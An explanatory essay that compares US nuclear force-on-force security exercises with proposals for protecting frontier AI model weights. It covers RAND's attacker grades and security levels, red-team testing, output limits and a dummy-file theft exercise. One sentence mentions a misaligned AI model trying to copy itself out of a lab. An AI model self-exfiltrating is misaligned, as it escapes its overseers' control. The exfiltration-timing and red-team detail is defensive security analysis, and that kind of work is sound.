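# Nuclear force-on-force security exercises as a model for AI lab security

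## How a nuclear force-on-force inspection works

A force-on-force exercise is a staged attack on a guarded site. A trained team plays the attackers, the site's guards try to stop them, and referees rule on who has hit whom. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has run these exercises at power plants since 1991. They test whether the licensee, the company that holds a plant's NRC licence, can defend the plant against the design basis threat, which is the official description of the strongest attacker a site must be able to defeat.

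A paper audit can show that a plant has the fences, cameras and guards its security plan promises, but not whether the guards will notice an attack in time, go to the right places and shoot straight. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a site GAO staff visited that had cameras to check alarms, bullet-resistant posts and a barrier of concrete blocks and boulders. In all three mock attacks there, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area. In two they reached their targets, though those results were unclear because the guards might already have shot them. In two of the three attacks, guards had left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allows, leaving nobody to cover the hole in the perimeter. An auditor reading the plan would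 not have found that mistake. The licensee told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC judged its defence adequate at a second inspection.

NRC staff wrote in a background enclosure to a February 2026 policy paper that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans, even at sites that have been through several rounds.

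### Why people who protect AI models study nuclear plants

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, in some cases for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, according to the research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. If the weights become public, nobody can retrieve them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests this could be worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use the model too.

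Private companies hold these weights, and some of the likely thieves are states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that preventing theft by such attackers may exceed what the private sector can do, citing RAND's finding that it may be impossible without government help. Nuclear plants are in a similar position. A private company employs private guards, the public would bear much of the harm if they failed, and a government agency decides how good they have to be. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last reviewed in 2020, says the agency knew of no other federal regulator that ran force-on-force exercises at private sites, although the Departments of Energy and Defense use them to test their own security.

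### The legal duty

Congress wrote the exercises into law in 2005, as Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act. The section is short, and it now stands in the title of the U.S. Code on *The Public Health and Welfare*. It places three main duties on the NRC:

- The NRC must evaluate security at least once every three years at each facility in the classes it selects, and the evaluation must include force-on-force exercises.
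- The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable".
- The NRC must mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result, as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".

The NRC must also ensure that licensees correct serious defects, and must report the results to Congress every year. It may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a plant under a heightened threat. Before the law existed, it had stopped the exercises for a similar reason from September 2001 to February 2003, when guards were already on their highest alert and a mock attack would have distracted them.

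The three-year interval is the law's most definite requirement. Before September 2001, plants had an exercise about once every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The other two duties leave much to the NRC's judgement, and the section does not specify who must supply the attackers or write the scenario.

### Notice and planning

The NRC tells the plant in advance when the inspection will take place. In 2006, NRC officials said they gave 8 to 12 weeks' notice. They do this for safety and staffing reasons, since the licensee needs two complete sets of guards during the exercise, one to take part in it and one to keep protecting the plant. The schedule is not public.

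Inspectors then spend two separate weeks at the site. During the first, the planning week, they tour the plant, assess its written protective strategy, and check how many defenders it has and where they are posted. They also run table-top drills, using a mock-up of the site to play through a series of attacks and discuss what the police and other outside agencies would do. A table-top drill takes much less effort than a live mock attack, so inspectors can try many ideas before choosing one.

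The attackers aim for a target set. NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, the manual chapter in force from January 2026, defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel, unless plant operators took extraordinary steps. For example, if either of two pumps could keep the core cool, the attackers would have to destroy both, so the target set contains both and the guards can protect the core by saving either one. A plant has several target sets, and the guards do not know which one the attackers will choose.

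The inspectors use the drills, the tours and earlier inspection reports to write scenarios aimed at apparent weak points. They give these to the mock adversary force, which turns them into detailed mission narratives. The inspectors approve the narratives and pass them to the licensee, whose staff draw up the event and controller matrices, the working documents for running the exercise.

The visits are two weeks apart, which will increase to three weeks from 2027. Between visits, the mock adversary force rehearses, and the licensee can object to anything in the scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

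This arrangement makes secrecy difficult. The test depends on the guards not learning the plan, but some of the licensee's staff must know it to prepare the exercise. GAO found that a large number of people had access to scenario information after signing a nondisclosure form, although the NRC, in a 2013 blog post, described the night's target set as a closely guarded secret between the attackers and the inspection team.

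### Attackers, lasers and referees

The nuclear industry manages both teams that currently supply the mock adversary force for NRC-led exercises at power reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, runs one, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra run the other. A licensee may also form its own team, subject to NRC review and approval. The NRC sets standards for the attackers' fitness, tactics, communications and firearms skills. It introduced these standards after 2001 because plants had been drawing attackers from their own guards, other plants' guards and police tactical teams, and the quality varied.

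When the NRC calls these teams independent, it means independent of the guards they attack, not of the industry. This distinction mattered more in 2014, when the security company G4S managed the attackers and also guarded a number of plants. According to the NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the agency responded by requiring a clear separation between the two functions and keeping control of how it designed and ran the inspections.

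Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command also help the inspectors write scenarios and judge the guards, and they advise the attackers. They give their own evaluation of the attackers' performance, which is perhaps their most useful job, because a weak attack would make even a poorly defended site look secure.

Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser beams. The equipment, known as MILES (Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System), records hits and misses. Before the NRC adopted it, participants judged for themselves who had shot whom. The NRC made laser gear part of the inspection procedure in November 2004, and according to GAO, inspectors have used it in every exercise since. At one site, the equipment showed that several guards were firing at attackers too far away to hit, which people would otherwise have argued about. The NRC obtains standardized gear through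 the Department of Energy because NRC staff found that licensees' own sets differed too much in safety and capability.

Controllers accompany the participants on both sides as referees, because lasers alone cannot determine every outcome. NRC's *Performance Evaluation Program*, a public procedure for the exercises that plants run themselves, describes some of their work. Controllers must decide quickly whether a player is out of action, for example after shooting that involves "false cover", an object that blocks a laser but would not stop a bullet. They also give players information and use "bomb cards" to set off simulated alarms for alarm station staff.

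The licensee being inspected assigns and trains the referees, and GAO found that their quality varied widely. One site used volunteers with no security background, and the NRC concluded that their poor training was one reason the exercises there never reached a definite result.

To limit conflicts of interest, the NRC relies on a separate mock adversary force, standard laser gear, and scenarios that its own inspectors write with little input from the licensee. None of these safeguards applies when the NRC only observes an exercise that a plant runs itself. Under an April 2026 decision, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), licensees may take a larger part in writing scenarios, and the NRC will later move to observing a single exercise that the licensee conducts.

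### The attack and the result

The mock adversary force attacks during the second week on site, the exercise week. The normal guard force stays on duty and takes no part, while the second guard force defends the plant against the mock attackers. The attackers try to reach every item in the target set and simulate its destruction. In the exercises GAO watched, their resources included a simulated vehicle bomb, explosives and an insider who passed them information. Some attacks took place during the day and others at night.

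In 2006, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days. The NRC later cut this to two, then to one on 1 January 2026, when it also began closer observation of one exercise that the licensee runs. In the policy paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0015, 2026), NRC staff gave reasons to prefer two attacks. A single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one narrow line of attack.

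The NRC calls an exercise effective if the guards protect the target set, and ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying or compromising every component in it. Until the end of 2025, the NRC also had a "marginal" rating for exercises in which the attackers destroyed part of the set before the guards stopped them. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 still used that category, but the manual for 2026 does not contain it, so the NRC presumably now rates such exercises effective.

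An exercise is indeterminate if an anomaly distorts it so badly that nobody can tell who won. Refereeing failures can cause this. Even a successful defence can make an exercise indeterminate, if the guards used methods that weren't part of the site's strategy or their training. This makes sense if the purpose is to test the strategy, because guards who improvise well one night have not shown that the next shift could do the same.

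After the mock attack, the licensee critiques its own performance, and the inspectors assess that critique as well as the fighting. For plants' own drills, the NRC says the main things to check are whether enough guards responded, arrived in time, took up protected positions with the right weapons, and kept the attackers from completing a target set. The inspectors raise any problem they saw that the licensee missed. They also stay at the site until the licensee has put a temporary fix in place for any serious gap, with the permanent repair to follow. At the first inspection GAO attended, the inspectors' feedback left out several potential problems that team members had noted, but it was better at the next two.

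Force-on-force inspections take a lot of inspectors' time. SECY-26-0015 put the old procedure at 393 nominal hours per three-year cycle, with a minimum of 92. The nominal figure averages 131 hours a year, nearly half of the 287 planned for all eleven security procedures. It may overstate recent practice, because in June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to carry out only the minimum samples in security inspections. But it leaves out the time of the attackers, the controllers and the second guard force.

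### Where the exercise differs from a real attack

The NRC calls the ways an exercise departs from reality "artificialities". The most obvious is advance notice of the date, which lets guards prepare. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) recalls that plant owners in the 1990s strengthened their security before the tests. Edwin Lyman works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long criticised the NRC. But GAO also had concerns about timing. The inspectors it watched kept to the same schedule of day and night attacks at each exercise, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed window opened, so guards could guess the hour of an attack.

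Safety measures can give the guards more information about the attack. Before one exercise, during a walk around the site to check for hazards, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards where the attackers were heading. At another inspection, the guards could see attackers taking up their starting positions inside the protected area. The NRC later revised its procedure for the safety walks, but some disclosure is hard to avoid when people with blank-firing weapons are moving around a working nuclear plant in the dark.

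Simulated weapons can malfunction, and faulty laser gear contributed to the NRC's decision to repeat one of the inspections that GAO observed. Controllers also call time-outs. Real attacks have no such pauses, which presumably give both sides a chance to think. The NRC lists excessive time-outs among the signs of a badly run exercise.

The exercise ends once the guards have defeated the attackers, so if that happens at the outer fence, the inner defences go untested. Industry officials told GAO that they would rather let the attackers go on to challenge each layer of defence in turn. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering, but said they would first have to work out how to do it.

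Most of these artificialities probably favour the guards, but some favour the attackers. For example, the site only simulates calling the local police, so no officers come to help. NRC staff also consider some simulated tactics unfair to the defenders, such as those involving an "unattended opening", a narrow passage that crosses a security boundary. In SECY-26-0015, they planned to stop testing such tactics in live exercises and to look for the weaknesses through other inspections. This would remove some unconvincing simulations, but the NRC would return to judging the defence of these routes without seeing it tested in a mock attack.

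## The attacker a site must be able to stop

The result of a mock attack means little unless one knows how strong the attackers were meant to be, since a large enough army could overrun any guard force. For nuclear sites, the NRC specifies this in advance in the design basis threat. People who work on AI security use a similar idea, but their scale includes much stronger attackers.

### The public threat and the secret one

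The public part of the threat description is a short regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, whose current text appears under *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The attackers it describes have military training, are willing to die and know which equipment to look for. They may carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents. They can arrive as one group through a single entry point, as several groups through different ones, or as individuals. An insider may help them by supplying information, disabling alarms or joining the fighting. The site must also prepare for truck bombs and boat bombs, either of which may accompany an assault, and for "a cyber attack", with no indication of how skilled the hackers would be.

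The regulation doesn't specify the size of the attacking force, the size of the bomb or the exact weapons. Those details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that explains most of the current wording, gives operational security as the reason. The NRC did show drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members had to plan against them, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC treats these documents as guidance, so it can change them without a public rulemaking if the changes stay within the scope of the regulation. This lets the agency react quickly to new intelligence, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the threat has grown or shrunk.

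The NRC's commissioners decide what threat a site must be able to stop, using staff assessments that intelligence and law enforcement agencies review. To decide how many attackers to assume, the staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare large ones. They also looked separately at attacks on protected sites and at terrorist training manuals. The staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than every attack someone could imagine.

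Design basis threats have been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's Q&A on the 2007 rule. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency strengthened them by order in April 2003, and plants had to add guards, patrols and barriers and screen their staff more strictly. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation and consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and help from several insiders. The 2007 rule made the main features of the 2003 orders permanent. It also dropped the vague phrases "several persons" and "small group", required reactors to prepare for several groups attacking at once, and added boat bombs and cyber attack. The staff later proposed giving the attackers more capabilities, but the proposal failed in a 2–2 commission vote in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*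 (2014).

### Sabotage and theft

The NRC defines two design basis threats. Power reactors must defend against radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could expose the public to radiation. Category I fuel facilities, which hold large amounts of material such as highly enriched uranium, must also stop people from stealing it. The public wording of the two threats is almost the same. Sites must prepare for them differently, but the NRC keeps those differences classified.

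Theft is a closer comparison than sabotage for model weights. Saboteurs at a reactor fail if the guards save any part of the target set, whereas a thief needs only one copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a forgotten and less secure copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. But a thief also has to get away, which gives the defenders a second chance to stop the theft.

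Some nuclear material is hard to steal because it is heavy or dangerous to handle. Spent fuel is so hot and radioactive that the NRC considers most of it "self-protecting". In 2005 the agency let the Catawba power plant test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium without following all of the theft rules, partly because each was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. Model weights have a modest version of this protection, since the files are very large and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the building. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft.

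### Where the nuclear threat stops

The NRC limits the threat to what "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against. It excludes attacks from the air because shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons, and a company would struggle to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire in time. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC refused and relied instead on airline security, the military and measures to limit the damage after a crash.

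A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses licensees from protecting a plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor adopted it in 1967 amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Some commenters asked why the exemption did not cover al-Qaeda. The NRC answered that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their nationality or sponsor. So a plant does not have to defeat a foreign army, but it must be able to defeat a small team sent by a foreign government if the team's size and weapons fall within the design basis threat.

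Some critics of the cap suspected that "reasonably" was a way to consider cost, which a 1987 court ruling forbids the NRC to do when it decides what protection is adequate. The agency denied this and pointed to the legal limits on the weapons that private guards may carry. Those limits are a good reason to leave out air defence but a weaker reason to cap the number of attackers on the ground, because a company can usually hire more guards. Other commenters wanted at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, and the NRC replied that one official report had counted four separate hijackings. Others argued that the government should take over if private guards could not meet the real threat. The NRC replied that it had no power to order this, and that two chains of command inside one plant could make the reactor less safe.

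The industry accepted the cap and argued that any stronger threat would conflict with 10 CFR 50.13. The NRC rejected that too, since private guards might get better weapons in future. It also declined to define exactly where the licensee's responsibility ends and the government's begins, and said it expected guards to keep fighting a stronger attacker with declining effectiveness. Because the cap is based on the defender's abilities, a site can meet it in full and still be unable to stop an attack that intelligence agencies consider credible.

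### Two changes in 2026

In SECY-26-0015, NRC staff notified the commissioners of a plan to evaluate a method that the industry was developing for scoring attack scenarios. The method would limit how many design basis threat attributes the mock attackers could use in one scenario. It is based on a Department of Energy scoring matrix, which the NRC would adapt to its own design basis threat. The staff did not ask the commissioners to approve the plan.

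They reasoned that a scenario should be hard but winnable, and that planners should concentrate on the most probable tactics. A common score could also make exercises at different sites easier to compare. The staff conceded that it might create "a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT". That perception seems accurate, because a site might beat a truck bomb in one exercise and an insider in the next without ever facing both together. With only one NRC-led exercise every three years, many combinations would go untested. Much depends on where the maximum is set, and the industry is drafting the method.

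The other change concerns what counts as sabotage. On 26 June 2026 the NRC published *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a proposed rule on security and drug testing that follows an executive order on reforming the agency. According to the NRC's announcement, the rule's aims include lower regulatory burden and more options for new reactor designs. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* described the physical security part as a move from prescriptive to performance-based rules. Lyman says a recent proposed rule, presumably this one, would redefine radiological sabotage by the radiation dose to the public. He says that if guards failed to prevent a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC would not call it sabotage, because the projected doses would be within acceptable limits.

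One argument for judging sabotage this way is that the rules exist to protect the public, and a meltdown that stays inside the containment building does much less harm. But the site's defence then depends on predicting what will escape while armed attackers are inside the plant. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2011 Fukushima disaster showed that containment cannot completely block releases in the worst conditions, such as several hours without cooling. Core damage is a more cautious threshold because it comes before a release.

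### RAND's scale of attackers

The scale that most AI security proposals now use comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to attack model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It then estimated how feasible each one was for five grades of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions and extend them to the protection of research know-how. Each grade is roughly comparable to the following effort on a single operation:

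| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
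| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but start with access to the organisation. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5, the top grade, covers larger operations, and only a handful reach it.

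Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection needed against the matching grade. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents becomes feasible, then adjusted the result with the experts. The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The higher levels are therefore closer to informed guesses than to tested standards. RAND describes all five levels as benchmarks that security teams should adapt.

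Unlike in the design basis threat, the resources of each attacker on RAND's scale are public, and a lab can choose which attacker to prepare for. The attacker in the design basis threat is probably near OC3, where RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations. The match is rough because the NRC describes people storming a fence, while RAND mostly describes people trying to steal data unnoticed.

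### SL5 and the present state of the labs

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the top level into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs. They assume RAND's OC5 attacker and focus mainly on a lab close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, although the first draft has no measures specific to that danger.

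The draft, version 0.1, dates from March 2026 and mainly covers what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware. Systems that hold the weights would sit in enclaves within a network that has no outside connection, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who had got past every other defence. The requirements apply to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the lab itself chooses. A lab could therefore raise the threshold so that the same theft no longer counted as a failure at SL5, much as the NRC reportedly redefined sabotage.

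No lab appears to be at SL5 yet. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible". In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart spoke of making it an option for US labs within three years, and the 2026 draft aims for 2028 or 2029. Some of the engineering is still at the design stage. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) proposes an architecture for SL5 buildings that run trained models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. That is weak evidence that the measures are in place, and it doesn't show whether they stop attacks.

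### Hostile states

The two systems differ most in how they treat attacks by foreign governments. The NRC's cap leaves an attack by a foreign military to the armed forces, while SL5 is designed for attacks by foreign governments. If a regulator asked what a private AI company could reasonably be expected to defeat, it would probably exclude OC5 and perhaps OC4 attackers, who include some of those with the strongest motive.

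The nuclear cap is easier to accept because other agencies are responsible for threats above it, for example through air patrols and airport security. Much of the equivalent help for AI labs has only been proposed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government powers.

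But the NRC's reasoning does not require a lab to ignore states. The 1967 rule was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could carry out, and stealing weights usually doesn't take a military. A foreign intelligence agency may bribe an employee or exploit a software flaw, as a criminal group would, but with more people and more patience. The NRC defines its threat by capability, and an AI regulator could do the same but set a different limit. It could leave defense against armed assault by a foreign military to the government and still require the lab to resist covert theft, whoever is behind it.

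### Testing at a lower level

A lab that cannot stop the most capable states could still be examined at a lower level, such as SL3, and state which level was used. RAND recommends that organisations generally make one level work well before investing in the next. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues for a phased standard, from current best practice up to protection from state attackers, which would let companies show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. An SL3 examination would also use an attacker about as strong as the one in the nuclear exercises, so the nuclear experience would be more relevant.

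However, RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a lab could pass at SL3 with no defence against any of them. A test limited to hacking would also miss weaknesses to bribery and break-ins, and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. The mock attackers would need the full range of methods available at the stated level, or the test would have the same problem as the NRC's scoring method.

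People may also start to treat the stated level as the real limit of the danger. The guards GAO watched did this when they left their posts after a headcount. A lab that passed at SL3 would have good evidence that it can stop criminals and disgruntled employees, but it should not use that result to reassure anyone about foreign intelligence agencies.

Even a well-chosen attacker level becomes outdated. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable, and Lyman cites AI-assisted cyber attacks and drones with military capabilities as reasons to strengthen nuclear security. The NRC can update its secret documents, but the public regulation still has three words on cyber attack. Lyman also says the agency has never required defences against drones. RAND warned that its feasibility estimates described the present and could change substantially.

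The budgets in RAND's scale will probably become outdated fastest. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten experienced hackers, an OC3 operation no longer needs ten salaries, and many more people can afford one. The definition of OC5 is more durable because it refers to expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a standard that rises as the field advances. Labs have to order secure buildings and hardware years in advance, so a lab that starts now has to plan for the attackers of 2028 or 2029.

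## Testing an AI lab by mock attack

AI companies already arrange some mock attacks on themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, reports that Microsoft and Google keep in-house red teams, groups authorised to attack the company as a real adversary would. Newer firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside teams occasionally. These tests are voluntary, and AI security standards are not yet developed enough to specify how strong the attackers should be or what counts as a defeat. RAND researchers have made two proposals that would specify more of this, one as advice to labs and the other as an outline for a law.

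### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND's 2024 report recommends some form of testing at each of its five security levels, with each level adding to the ones before it.

| Level | Testing |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab's own staff look for weaknesses at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and carries out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) before the lab considers it secure. The lab also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws |
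| SL3 | The security team tests continuously, and someone tests the buildings too. A well-funded, elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and employee login details |
| SL4 | The outside team has a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Testers also start inside the protected system and try to get data out, and software does the same automatically |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top experts searches for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

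From SL3 upwards, RAND wants testers to attack each independent layer of security separately, and it counts the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. This is much stricter than the nuclear rule, under which guards can let attackers through the fence and still pass if they protect one pump. Attacking each layer separately also ensures that testers reach the inner defences, which they may not do in a nuclear exercise.

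A commercial red team can't match the resources of an intelligence agency. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, suggested a workaround in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The lab gives the team "privileges" that stand in for what a state could obtain. For example, the team might start with credentials as if it had stolen them, or hold three cards that each let it declare one difficult system overcome. If the team then wins, the lab can't object that a real attacker would have lacked the cards, because a state could overcome those systems without them.

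Nuclear exercises similarly use a controller to rule on what a truck bomb would have done to a power plant, since no real bomb is detonated. But somebody has to decide how many cards the attackers get, and a lab that wanted an easy pass would argue for few. The NRC's planned scoring method for scenarios has the same weakness.

Nevo adds conditions that nuclear exercises only partly meet. The security team should not receive reports of what the attackers are doing, since an intruder is easier to catch when people are expecting one. The attackers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed. They also need permission to try break-ins and approach employees, within ethical limits, as well as to attack computers.

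### A law that would require government tests

Mitch and colleagues outline a hypothetical regime called SAFE-AI, in which the largest developers would have to accept such tests. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator with powers to inspect and fine. The regulator would sort developers into tiers by how much computation they used to train a model, as a rough proxy for what the model can do. Developers in the top tier, above 10^26 operations, would face regular audits and penetration tests by the government. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have yearly audits, and the smallest would certify themselves.

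Top-tier developers would also have to meet outcome standards, which specify the required result but let the lab choose the method. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a duty to stop sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or tampering with model weights.

That wording covers stronger attackers than the standards are meant to stop. In their footnotes, Mitch and colleagues aim the outcome standards at roughly SL3 to SL4, and neither level covers a leading state's top-priority operations. If the testers played the strongest states, a lab could reach the intended level and still fail the standard as written. The regulator would need to specify how strong an attacker the testers should play before the first test, as the NRC does, or people would argue about it afterwards.

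Red teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could carry out the tests and report to the regulator, which would recommend improvements. A lab that failed an audit or broke the rules would first get a correction plan with deadlines, such as 90 days for moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones. It could be fined if it didn't make the repairs, but presumably not merely for losing a mock attack. Fines for critical violations, such as systemic security failures, would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the violations continued. The regulator could also halt training or deployment.

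Thirty days is slow by nuclear standards, since NRC inspectors don't leave a plant until every serious gap has a temporary fix. A lab might need a month to rebuild a faulty system properly, but it could usually disconnect the system or restrict access to it on the first day, and a regulator could require that.

Neither RAND report names force-on-force exercises as its model. Mitch and colleagues compared seven existing security regimes and drew on nuclear regulation. They describe regulators verifying compliance through audits, reports, automated monitoring and self-certification, but not through mock attacks. The practice they take from the NRC is using incident reports to decide where to inspect. Their precedent for government red teams is the free testing that NSA and CISA already offer to defence contractors.

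### Months rather than minutes

An assault on a nuclear plant is over quickly, and the guards will know it is happening even if they fail to stop it. Someone stealing model weights wants the theft never to be discovered, and can spend a long time inside the network before taking anything. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers had an estimated 14 months of undetected access to their victims, according to Nevo. The victims included several US government departments. IAPS notes that Chinese state groups have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or years.

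A realistic test of a lab therefore has to be long. CISA's red team spent eight months on one assessment of a federal civilian agency, imitating a sophisticated state attacker. Mitch and colleagues estimate from commercial providers' websites that a typical private engagement lasts two to three months. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence about how particular states operate, which a private firm would struggle to match.

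Government red teams are short of staff, and CISA lost some of its red-team personnel in early 2025. Labs may also not welcome these teams, because labs have trade secrets and users' data to protect and may not want the government to learn of their weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers and the lab's defenders work side by side. This would help the defenders learn, but it wouldn't show whether they would notice an intruder on their own.

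A lab can keep a mock attack secret more easily than a nuclear plant can. Nuclear guards have to know about an exercise for their own safety, but nobody will be shot if a lab's security team mistakes a test for a real intrusion, so the lab can tell only a few people. But real attackers may also strike during an eight-month test, and the lab is unlikely to have a second security team on standby, as a plant has a second guard force. Someone therefore has to be able to check quickly whether an intruder belongs to the red team.

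Nuclear exercises offer little guidance on the hacking part of a mock attack. The design basis threat includes a cyber attack, but the NRC inspects cyber security under a separate procedure. Its public descriptions of force-on-force exercises do not make clear whether the mock attackers ever combine hacking with an assault. A lab would do better to test physical and cyber security together, because an employee's pass, a weak door and a badly configured server might each look harmless to the specialist who checks it, yet together let an attacker in.

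### Timing a theft with a dummy file

Suppose a lab fills a 2-terabyte dummy file with random data and stores it behind the same protections as its real weights. The size is realistic, since RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up 1 terabyte or more. The red team wins if it copies the file to an outside machine that the organisers control. Because the file contains only random data, copying it does not release a working model.

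Copying a two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. If the security team notices the transfer after six hours and needs one more hour to cut the connection, the attackers will have the whole file at the faster speed but only 31.5 gigabytes, about 1.6% of it, at the slower one.

An upload limit therefore works like a barrier at a nuclear plant. It slows the attackers without stopping them, which gives the defenders time to find them and respond. The delay helps little if nobody is watching. An intruder who went unnoticed for 14 months could copy the file more than 20 times at 10 megabits per second.

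RAND's own example limits are much tighter. For SL4, it suggests hardware that restricts total outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For SL3, one option is a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns only 400 kilobytes of results an hour.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
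| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 100 gigabytes per year (5% of the file) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | About 570 years | About 57 years |

The right-hand column allows for the possibility that a thief may not need all of the weights. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual size. The organisers of an exercise should probably make the same assumption and declare the attackers the winners once they have taken 200 gigabytes.

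Tight output limits can interfere with legitimate work. A hundred gigabytes a year is about 3 kilobytes, or roughly one page of plain text, per second. A single research server could perhaps work within that limit, but a data centre answering millions of users could not. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Mock attacks could provide some evidence of whether the limits work, for example by giving similar teams the same starting point with and without the limit.

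The exercise can be short if the red team begins on the server that holds the dummy file, as in RAND's SL4 test. This version is the closest to force-on-force because it has a clear start, target and winner. Network records should show how much data left, which leaves less room for dispute than a mock gunfight does. However, this version skips the break-in, so the lab also needs the long covert campaign to find out whether it would notice an intruder getting in.

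### How a lab differs from a plant

A plant's guards can recover from a bad start, but a lab can't get a stolen copy back and may never notice the theft. So the result of a test should depend on when the lab noticed the intruders as well as on whether the file got out. Nevo has heard of organisations that say their red teams always get in but never escape detection, which is weak reassurance if nobody rewarded the teams for staying hidden.

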